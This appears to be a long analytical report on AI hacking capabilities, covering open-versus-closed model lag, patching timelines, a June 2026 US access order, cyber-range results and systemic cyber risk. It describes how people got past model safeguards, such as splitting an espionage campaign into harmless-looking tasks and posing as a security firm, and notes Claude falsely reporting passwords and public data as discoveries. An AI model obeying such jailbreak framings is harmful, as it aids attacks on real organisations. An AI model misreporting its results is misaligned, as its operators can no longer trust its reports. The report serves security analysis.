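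Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and like one from almost seven months earlier on the networks. UK AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer networks to test on. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged closed models by six to ten months.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and also found it about four months behind in hacking, but about six months behind overall. It was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, which had improved sharply in April. In July, a month before GLM-5.3 came out, UK AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat that improvement.

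In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the cyber capabilities of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the same result in *The Epoch Brief*, comparing the best open model at the time with closed models from "6-7 months ago". Six to seven months before October was March or April, around the time of Mythos Preview. By October, GLM-5.3 had been available for about two months, so attackers may have waited less than six to seven months for these capabilities.

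The measured lag between closed and open models depends on the counting method. Suppose a closed model appears on 1 January, a better one overtakes it on 1 March, and an open model matches the first on 1 May. UK AISI would count from the first closed model's release to the open model's release and get four months. For its general index of AI ability, Epoch AI instead takes the best open model available each day and finds the last day on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. On 1 May that gives a lag of about two months, which then grows daily until a better open model arrives. The time between releases is the more useful measure for defenders who want to know how long they have before an open model matches a closed one.

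Epoch AI estimates that open models trailed closed ones in general capability by an average of four months from January to May 2026, or six if the open model has to score higher outright. Its earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the general gap widened slightly while the hacking gap measured by UK AISI narrowed. Epoch AI thinks its figure may be too low because open-weight developers seem to tune their models more heavily to public tests, and closed companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

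The most recent estimate falls within the same broad range. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. For hacking, the best current estimate is four to seven months, but the next important capability may take less time.

### Who has time to patch

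Whether a few months is enough depends on who is defending. Count time in months from the first appearance of a capability. Let D be the month when a defender gets it, N the number of months the defender then needs to find and patch its weaknesses, and A the month when attackers get it. Then:

exposed time = N − (A − D), or zero if the result is negative

A bank that gets access in month 0 and needs six months to patch is safe if attackers arrive in month 8. A power utility that gets access in month 6 and needs a year to patch will finish in month 18, so the same attackers have ten months to strike. The table varies these invented cases.

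| Defender | Access (D) | Months to patch (N) | Attackers arrive (A) | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Utility | 6 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Bank, faster spread | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Utility, faster spread | 6 | 12 | 4 | 14 |
| Utility with immediate access | 0 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Utility that waits for open weights | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |

If the lag is four months, the low end of UK AISI's range, even the bank is exposed for a while. Getting access six months sooner would help the utility as much as halving its patching time. Either change would cut its exposure from ten months to four.

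In the last row, the utility gets the capability from an open-weight model on the same day as the attackers. Delaying that model would push both dates back equally, so the utility would still be exposed for 12 months. The delay would help only if the utility used the extra time for preparation that needs no AI, or if someone else fixed its software in the meantime.

The release of open weights is a reasonable date for A because the developer can no longer monitor or ban users after that, and users can remove the model's safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but UK AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of other recent open models. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack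 cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for similar older Claude models.

Some attackers get dangerous capabilities before models that have them are openly released. An intelligence service may train its own model or steal someone else's, and a patient criminal may get past the safeguards on a commercial one. Attackers who can do none of these things have to wait for the open release, so its date matters most for small groups.

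N isn't fixed either. A defender that repairs its worst weaknesses first removes much of the danger before month N, while one that has to compete with everyone else for security engineers will take longer. In October 2026, so many critical flaws became public at once that people called it Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, cited a report that emergency responders were strained but took this as a sign that the system was working, though it could have been both strained and working.

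The calculation also covers only one capability. If a new one appeared every four months and the utility kept to its original schedule, attackers would have the second and third before the utility finished patching against the first. From month 8 onwards, the utility would never be fully safe. This raises the hazard rate in the earlier formula for as long as AI keeps improving at that pace.

### The order of June 2026

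In June 2026 the US government briefly controlled D for most of the world. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted Glasswing partners. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

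Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

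The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to demonstrate how an attacker could use one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the problem was minor. If its tests are right, though, the order blocked little that attackers could not do with other models.

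The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) put the interruption at 18 days. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic made security commitments. Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about serious bypasses.

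An 18-day delay adds only a little over half a month to anyone's exposed time. A lasting order of this kind would do more damage, because foreign defenders who depend on American models would have to wait for open-weight ones (the last row of the table), while attackers would lose very little.

### Defenders in other countries

American organisations got access first in the staged return in June. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, at home and abroad, and the next day it announced that access to both models was back. It named Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the Glasswing partners and said there were international partners too, but didn't say who or where they were. Britain's government had a different kind of early access through UK AISI, which helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Such testing helps British officials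 anticipate new capabilities, but it doesn't fix security flaws in British hospitals' software.

Computing power is also unevenly distributed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That leaves less than a fifth for all other countries, rich and poor. Because a bank in Nairobi can rent a model that runs in Virginia, these figures are a better guide to who could keep using AI after an order like the one in June than to who uses it now.

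Access depends on price as well as permission. A large bank can easily afford an $85 test run, but a small utility may need thousands of runs to check all its systems. Cheap open-weight models reduce this cost, and UK AISI points out that users can run them privately and that no provider can withdraw them. A release that arms attackers may also give defenders in poorer countries their first dependable access to the same capability.

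Such defenders can benefit from early access that only others have. When a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in widely used software and the maker repairs it, every user gets the repair, and D hardly matters. But installing it takes time, and attackers can learn from the published repair where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 work from fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but had not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox users could do nothing until the update reached them, and an organisation that installs updates months late would give attackers those extra months.

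## What AI changes in a cyberattack

A cyberattack has several stages. The attacker chooses a target, finds a flaw in its defences, gets in, moves through the network towards something valuable, and then steals, locks or breaks it. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that AI was unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to help them pursue it faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. How much AI helps varies by stage.

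### From choosing a target to doing damage

Before AI, attackers could already use ordinary programs to scan the internet for exposed machines, but it took them a long time to read the results and work out what each organisation does and which of its systems matter. A language model can do this for thousands of organisations at once, in most languages, so attackers no longer have to limit themselves to a few well-known ones.

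Finding a new software flaw used to require rare skills, so many attackers relied on published flaws that their targets had not yet patched. A flaw unknown to the software's maker, called a zero-day, is more valuable because no patch exists. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total is the fairer price. It is still far less than a team of specialists would charge for months of work.

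The attacker gets in by exploiting the flaw, using a stolen password or deceiving an employee with a false message. AI makes it easy to write a different message to every employee. The published tests cover this stage less than the others, since the attacker started inside the network in UK AISI's earlier simulations.

Moving through the network takes patience, because the attacker has to study each machine, find a way to the next one and avoid setting off alarms. An AI agent can work on this day and night, and one person can supervise many agents. But AI has improved less at staying hidden. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of an OpenAI model, gave GPT-6 Astra 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

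In the last stage, AI helps attackers most when the damage requires knowledge few criminals have. Disrupting a waterworks, for example, requires an understanding of its pumps and controllers, and AI can supply some of that. Copying or encrypting files was already fast, and AI does much less to speed up ransom negotiations or money laundering.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that a campaign stays slow if any part of it does. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, including 20 for the last stage. If AI makes the earlier stages ten times faster, the whole attack takes 28 days, which is less than four times faster. Some attackers also work slowly on purpose to avoid notice, and a faster model doesn't help them much.

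### Why small targets become worth attacking

Let c be the cost of one attempt, p the chance that it succeeds, V the amount the attacker stands to collect, and k the cost of collecting it, including negotiation and laundering. An attempt is worth making when p(V − k) is greater than c, which means:

V > k + c/p

The right-hand side is the smallest prize that justifies an attack. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model's median cost to break into a simulated company network was $168. The table uses that figure for AI attacks. All the other numbers are invented.

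| Attacker | Cost per attempt (c) | Chance of success (p) | Cost of collecting (k) | Smallest prize worth attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | $20,000 | 20% | $5,000 | $105,000 |
| AI, equally successful | $168 | 20% | $5,000 | $5,840 |
| AI, less successful | $168 | 5% | $5,000 | $8,360 |
| AI, less successful, with cheap collection | $168 | 5% | $500 | $3,860 |
| AI against better defences | $168 | 0.5% | $5,000 | $38,600 |

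Attacking a dental practice that could pay $10,000 would waste the human team's time. The less successful AI attacker would make an average profit of $82 per attempt, or about $820,000 from trying 10,000 such businesses. A small organisation that was safe because nobody would bother to attack it loses that protection, even if its defences are as good as before.

The human share of the work now matters more. For the less successful AI attacker, collecting the money accounts for $5,000 of the $8,360 threshold, so even cheaper AI would change little unless collection also became cheaper. Better defences still help a great deal. Cutting the chance of success from 5% to 0.5% protects the dental practice again, at least from attackers who want money.

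A terrorist group does not need to make a profit, so it cares about how many attempts it can afford. With $10,000, it could not pay for even one attempt by the human team but could pay for 59 by AI. If each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 95%. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because a defence that stops one may well stop the rest. Lohn gives a similar example of an attacker who wants to cause havoc in a region, does not care which target fails, and attacks the police station, the dam, the electric grid and the fire department simultaneously.

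Each extra attempt also gives defenders another chance to notice the attacker, trace the attack and shut down the machines behind it. Lohn expects this to offset some of attackers' gain from scale, though it works better against a group that reuses its equipment than against many separate amateurs.

### What the hacking tests measured

AI models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024, and half of them by the time the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI's short tests include capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve hidden text. AISI calls its simulated networks cyber ranges.

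Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level capture-the-flag task. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. In The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps, it completed every step in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and results were still improving at that limit. An attacker willing to spend more would probably have done better.

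The institute also calculates time horizons for hacking, which are like METR's for software but use a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the doubling time of these horizons as eight months in an estimate from November 2025 and 4.7 months in one from February 2026. Leaving out any single model kept the second estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

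Going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take nearly two years at 4.7 months per doubling. Mythos Preview appeared about six months after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to establish a new trend, and few humans had attempted them for comparison. The longest would take an expert only 12 hours, so the test could no longer measure how good the best models were.

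These results came from easy targets. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. UK AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike its earlier ranges, this one had no deliberate way in, and it followed many practices that security experts recommend. The NCSC reviewed the design. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. According to Constantin, the median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired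 their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said his staff had expected it to be much longer before a model succeeded on the range.

UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so a member of the public who asked the same models to attack a network would get worse results. But the test shows what an intelligence service could do with its own model, and what anyone could do once an equally good open-weight model is released.

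Zero Energy also bears on whether AI can beat strong defences, but the answer depends on what counts as strong. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but its successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal. OpenAI considers that both Astra models meet this threshold, and UK AISI said its results supported this. A company that follows good security practice can no longer assume that it would keep a frontier model out, though a few exceptionally secure systems may still be out of reach.

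In response, the NCSC told all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models changes their risk calculus. The December results make it much harder to argue, as one could have in April, that only neglected networks are in danger.

### Planning attacks on industrial systems

Unlike office networks, computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines are often old and can be disrupted by unexpected commands, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service. The cybersecurity company Frenos tested whether AI could plan attacks on these computers. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts to put together a complete attack plan. They gave each model an objective and information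 about possible targets, and asked it to work out the steps to reach the objective.

Three of the models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts, and the best American one in 5.2%.

Surprisingly, an open-weight model did better than three frontier models. Some of the frontier models may have refused to help, which would presumably count as a failure, or they may know less about industrial equipment. Outsiders can't check because Frenos did not name any of the models. Frenos sells security, so alarming results are good for its business. But it guided the models with a fairly simple program, and its co-founder Harry Thomas said a better one could have raised their scores.

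The models only had to plan attacks. They did not have to break into anything, avoid detection or discover that the equipment was wired differently from the diagram. UK AISI has some evidence on execution from Cooling Tower, a cyber range that includes industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the result was little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. In May 2026, UK AISI reported that a later version had completed the range in three of ten attempts, though this range had no active defenders either.

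These studies make an attack on infrastructure look more feasible, but they don't show that one is imminent. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reported an NCSC warning based partly on who might want to carry out such an attack. The agency said China was probably the best equipped to do so. AI would mainly let a large state, which already has skilled hackers, prepare more attacks at once, while it would give a small group skills it never had.

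### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September.

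Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, from studying targets to sorting stolen data, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The operators got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless and telling Claude it was working for a legitimate security company. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results.

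Several security researchers objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces other defenders needed to confirm the story or look for the same intruders. The researchers also noted that the group relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools, and that few of the attacks succeeded. Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

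The complaint about missing evidence is fair. The percentage of work done by AI is also hard to interpret, because an agent that performs a thousand routine steps while a person makes five decisions has done nearly all the work, but perhaps not the difficult part. The rest of Anthropic's account is easier to believe now, because tests on later models have removed most of the reason to doubt that an AI could do such work, though they can't confirm what happened in 2025. Sonnet 4.5 could reliably finish 16-minute tasks in autumn 2025, which is about what someone would need for an attack divided into small pieces with a person making the main decisions.

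Whatever the exact share, the campaign fits what we would expect when each attempt takes little effort. A few operators could work on 30 organisations at once and accept failure at most of them. The targets were still large and valuable, as expected of a state looking for secrets. Criminals looking for money have more reason to attack smaller organisations too.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

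The offense-defense balance describes whether a technology makes it cheaper and more effective to attack or to defend. The political scientist Robert Jervis developed the idea in 1978 to explain when states are likely to fight. If attacking is easier, each side has more reason to strike. In ground warfare, a rule of thumb is that an invader needs three soldiers for every defender. Many people believe attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, but scholars have disagreed about this for decades, partly because they measure different things. For instance, an attacker may spend less than the defender but do little lasting damage.

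Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, left that debate aside and asked whether AI would shift the balance towards attackers or defenders. He collected nine arguments for each side and considered how better AI would affect each argument. He concluded that cyber conflict has too many aspects for a single answer.

Attackers choose their targets, timing and purpose, and they need to succeed only once. Targets are easy to find and often share the same weaknesses. Defenders also have to keep their systems running. An attacker whose tool crashes can try again, while a hospital that installs a faulty update may have to cancel surgeries. Defenders also have more bureaucracy. AI can cut the search for a flaw to hours, but someone still has to approve the repair and find a night when the system can go offline.

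Defenders, though, design the networks being attacked, so they can keep backups, disconnect dangerous equipment and watch everything that happens on their machines. When one company detects a new kind of attack, security software can also warn thousands of others, whereas attackers who share a technique risk revealing it to defenders.

An attacker needs to succeed against only one of many targets, but has to get past every barrier at that target. Suppose there are four barriers and an attacker has a 50% chance of passing each. The chance of passing all four is about 6%. If AI raises the chance at each barrier to 80%, the total rises to 41%, which makes the whole attack more than six times as likely to succeed. Adding four more such barriers would reduce the chance to 17%. AI could make those extra barriers affordable for small organisations by monitoring alarms that they have no staff to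 read.

Lohn describes an often overlooked advantage for defenders. A company can run the largest AI model it can afford on its own computers, while an intruder has to run a model on the victim's machines or send data to a model elsewhere, and either might attract attention. For example, a defender can easily scan a gigabyte of software for flaws, but an intruder who tried to scan it there or send it out would risk discovery. This advantage disappears when attackers can get a copy of the software, as they can with open-source programs, and study it on their own computers.

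Defenders can also slow an attack by requiring a person to approve large file transfers or mass deletions. This reduces productivity to some extent, but it takes away part of the advantage attackers get from AI's speed.

AI can weaken defences too. Attackers may trick a defensive AI agent into doing the damage for them if it has permission to shut down machines. Companies that replace staff with AI may also lose the people who knew how to run things by hand. Lohn's example is an autonomous car with no steering wheel, which the passenger can't take over after an attack.

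He thinks that small organisations could eventually gain the most. Today they can't afford good security staff, but if expert AI became widely available, they could set up their defences as well as a large company does. They also have fewer computers and programs to protect, so they might become harder to attack than large companies. The dental practice in the earlier example instead becomes a target because attacks are cheap. Either could happen to the same practice, depending on whether it starts using defensive AI before attackers arrive.

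### The short run and the long run

In his April 2025 study, Lohn judged that AI was often too unreliable to work alone or to turn a novice into a real hacker. He also described higher levels of ability that AI might reach, including an expert level at which it could find flaws and plan attacks as well as the best humans. The Zero Energy results put current models close to that level in some tasks, so his analysis of expert-level AI is now more relevant than his assessment of AI in 2025.

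Security professionals commonly say that the best attackers can breach any target given enough time, which would mean that expert AI attackers would often beat expert AI defenders. Lohn argues that this is true only while many undiscovered flaws remain. If defenders use AI to find and fix most of them, even a superhuman attacker may have little left to exploit.

An invented example shows how long that might take. A widely used set of programs contains 500 undiscovered flaws. Programmers add 100 a year and defenders remove 20% of the existing ones, so the total stays constant. Then AI lets defenders remove 60% a year. The total falls to 300 after one year, 220 after two and 188 after three, eventually settling at about 167. Defenders are much better off in the end, but in the first year an attacker with the same AI has hundreds of old flaws to look for.

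The final number also depends on how programmers write software. If AI leads them to write twice as much code with the same number of flaws per line, the total settles at 333 instead. If it helps them write cleaner code, the total falls further. Lohn thinks defenders could eventually rebuild some software so that a mathematical proof rules out whole classes of attack, and Goertzel hopes for this too. Even a superintelligence could break such software only by attacking an assumption behind the proof, such as the assumption that the hardware works as designed. Most encryption in use today has no such proof, so a sufficiently capable AI might break it.

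Defenders have started using AI to find and fix existing flaws. UK AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses that its engineers could repair, and every model found something worth fixing. To exploit one weakness, an attacker would have had to chain five independent steps. The engineers could follow the steps once they saw them, but thought a routine review would probably have missed the weakness. They concluded that any recent model is likely to be useful for this work, so defenders need not wait for access to the best one.

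Finding flaws is only useful if someone repairs them. Many operators of industrial systems are short of staff and money, and testing or upgrading their equipment may interrupt essential services. For them, the short run could last as long as the equipment does. Even the fast repair in the example takes about three years to approach its final level, as long as the whole transition period in the estimate Goertzel gave Shapira.

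## From break-ins to large-scale harm

Suspected North Korean hackers stole more than $13 billion in cryptocurrency from 2021 to 2026, according to an estimate by the analysis firm Chainalysis reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). Nearly half of that came from one theft, of $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026. Damage from cyberattacks is often concentrated like this, with a handful of events doing much of the harm. Most break-ins cost one organisation some money and disrupt its work for a few weeks.

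Cheaper attacks should make small break-ins more common. AI may also make disasters more likely, depending on why a few past attacks were so much worse than the rest.

Many attackers prefer to keep the damage small. A spy who breaks something reveals that someone is inside the system, and a criminal gang needs a victim who can pay. In May 2021 a gang called DarkSide locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol. The gang quickly announced that it only wanted money and did not want to cause problems for society, and within about a week it said it was closing down.

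Most victims also lose their systems while others nearby still have theirs. When one hospital loses its computers, ambulances drive to the next one and specialists come from elsewhere to help. Neither remedy works if all the hospitals in a region lose their computers at once.

### When many victims fail at once

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance per year of a serious computer failure. If the failures are unrelated, about ten hospitals fail each year, and the chance that 30 or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million. Now suppose that all 1,000 run the same program, and that only a flaw in that program can cause a serious failure. The average is still ten a year, but now all 1,000 hospitals fail together about once a century, and none fail in the other years.

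The NotPetya attack of June 2017 came close to this second case. Russian military hackers took control of the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, and used it to send destructive code to the program's business users. The code looked like ransomware, but paying could not bring the files back. It then spread between computers, partly with an attack tool leaked from the American National Security Agency. Three months earlier, Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw that tool exploited, but the code also stole passwords, so it could spread from one unpatched machine to many patched ones.

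NotPetya also infected foreign companies with an office in Ukraine. Andy Greenberg, in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), put the damage at about $870 million for the drug maker Merck and up to $300 million for the shipping company Maersk, and reported a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. The attack had wiped every copy of the database that controlled access to Maersk's network except one in Ghana, which survived because a power cut had disconnected it.

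On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by sending its customers a faulty update. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many of the crashed computers could not download a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. An attacker who controlled the same update system could also have erased the computers' data.

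Neither event required AI. But AI models can now find flaws in widely used programs, and an attacker needs such flaws to hit many victims at once.

AI agents may also let attackers break into many organisations at once without a flaw common to all of them. Until recently, hitting a thousand organisations in a day required either such a flaw or code that spread by itself. A thousand agents could each study a different network and find a different way in. At GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 per attempt, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000. If 5% succeeded, the attacker would control 50 networks.

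To damage all 50 at once, the attacker would have to wait quietly until it was ready to hit the last one. If each victim had a 2% chance per day of noticing, the chance that at least one noticed on any given day would be 64%, and that victim could warn the others. A spread-out attack therefore favours groups that are fast or very hard to detect. So far, AI has improved much less at hiding than at breaking in.

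### Power, water and the time it takes to recover

A break-in can also stop a physical service. In December 2015, hackers whom Western governments have linked to Russia cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian power companies. They had spent months inside the companies' networks. Engineers drove to the substations and switched all the power back on by hand within about six hours. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for roughly an hour.

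The second attack may have been a failed attempt at something much worse. Joe Slowik of Dragos, an industrial security company, concluded in 2019 that the hackers had probably meant to damage the equipment itself and that mistakes in their code had stopped them. Current AI models are good at catching mistakes in code, so a future attacker might use one to fix such mistakes before attacking.

Attacks on heating and water have been small as well. In January 2024, an attack on a heating company in Lviv left about 600 apartment buildings without heat for almost two days in freezing weather. The same month, hackers made a water tank overflow in Muleshoe, a small town in Texas. In April 2025, other hackers opened a valve at a Norwegian dam for about four hours. Neither attack on water systems injured anyone.

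A grid failure can do far more damage than these cases suggest. In August 2003, a blackout that began with overgrown trees and a broken alarm program in Ohio spread to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The official investigation estimated that it cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion, though most people had power again within two days. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City.

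These outcomes differ as much in recovery time as in the number of victims, and recovery slows when there are more victims than repair crews. Suppose a crew needs two days to repair a control centre and the country has 100 crews. If attackers hit 100 centres, all of them are working again after two days. If attackers hit 1,000, the crews need ten rounds of repairs, so the last centre is down for 20 days and the average centre for 11. Ten times as many victims then lead to 55 times as many lost days in total, 11,000 instead of 200.

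Replacing destroyed equipment takes longer still, because manufacturers build large transformers to order and often need two years or more to deliver one. An attack that destroys no equipment can still halt a victim's operations for weeks. One in 2025 stopped production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, which rates such events for insurers, estimated the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion, spread over about 5,000 organisations.

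| Event | Why the damage spread | Recovery | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 2003 (accident) | Failures passed along a connected grid | Most customers within two days | $4–10 billion in the United States |
| Ukrainian power cut, 2015 | Attackers reached three companies at once | About six hours | No reliable estimate |
| NotPetya, 2017 | A trusted update, then code that copied itself | Ten days to rebuild Maersk's network | More than $10 billion |
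| CrowdStrike, 2024 (accident) | The same update on 8.5 million computers | Hours to more than a week | $5.4 billion for large American companies |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Suppliers depended on one manufacturer | About five weeks | £1.9 billion |

Even NotPetya cost only about a hundredth of one percent of a year's world output. Estimates of much larger losses come from scenarios, such as a 2023 model by Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, which estimated that an attack on a major payment system would cost $3.5 trillion over five years. A loss on that scale would require payments to stop in many countries and stay stopped, which no attacker has come close to achieving.

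States may already be able to do more damage than they have done. Leiserson (2026), in *AI-Powered Cyber Threats Further Exposing Society's Fragile Foundations*, argues that attackers are gaining access to water, hospital and energy systems so that they can use it later. The article appeared on a site run by Claroty, which sells security for industrial equipment. American agencies reached a similar conclusion in February 2024, when they said that Volt Typhoon, a group working for the Chinese state, had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. China has presumably held back because it has no reason to start a blackout in peacetime and would face retaliation, and better AI would not change that.

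### Flaws in shared cryptography

The mathematics behind encryption and digital signatures is even more widely shared than software. Banks, phone makers and power companies buy programs from thousands of suppliers, but most of those programs rely on the same few schemes. A computer uses a digital signature to check that an update comes from the program's maker. An attacker who could forge signatures could pose as any maker that used the scheme and send malicious updates to all of that maker's customers, as Russia did to M.E.Doc's.

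Spies have disguised malware as a software update at least once. Flame, an espionage program that researchers discovered in 2012, mostly on computers in the Middle East, carried a forged Microsoft signature and could pass as a Windows update. Its creators forged the signature by exploiting a weakness in MD5, a hash function that cryptographers had known for years was unsafe. They used Flame on perhaps a thousand computers, though the same method might have worked on far more.

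AI began to find weaknesses of this type in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000.

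The attack effectively halves the strength of a HAWK key, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the work needed to break a key, so a fall from 128 bits to 64, for example, makes the work about 18 quintillion times smaller. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (September 2026).

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA within weeks. RSA is an older scheme that relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. One weakness lets an attacker get past older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk, as Digg reported in *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*.

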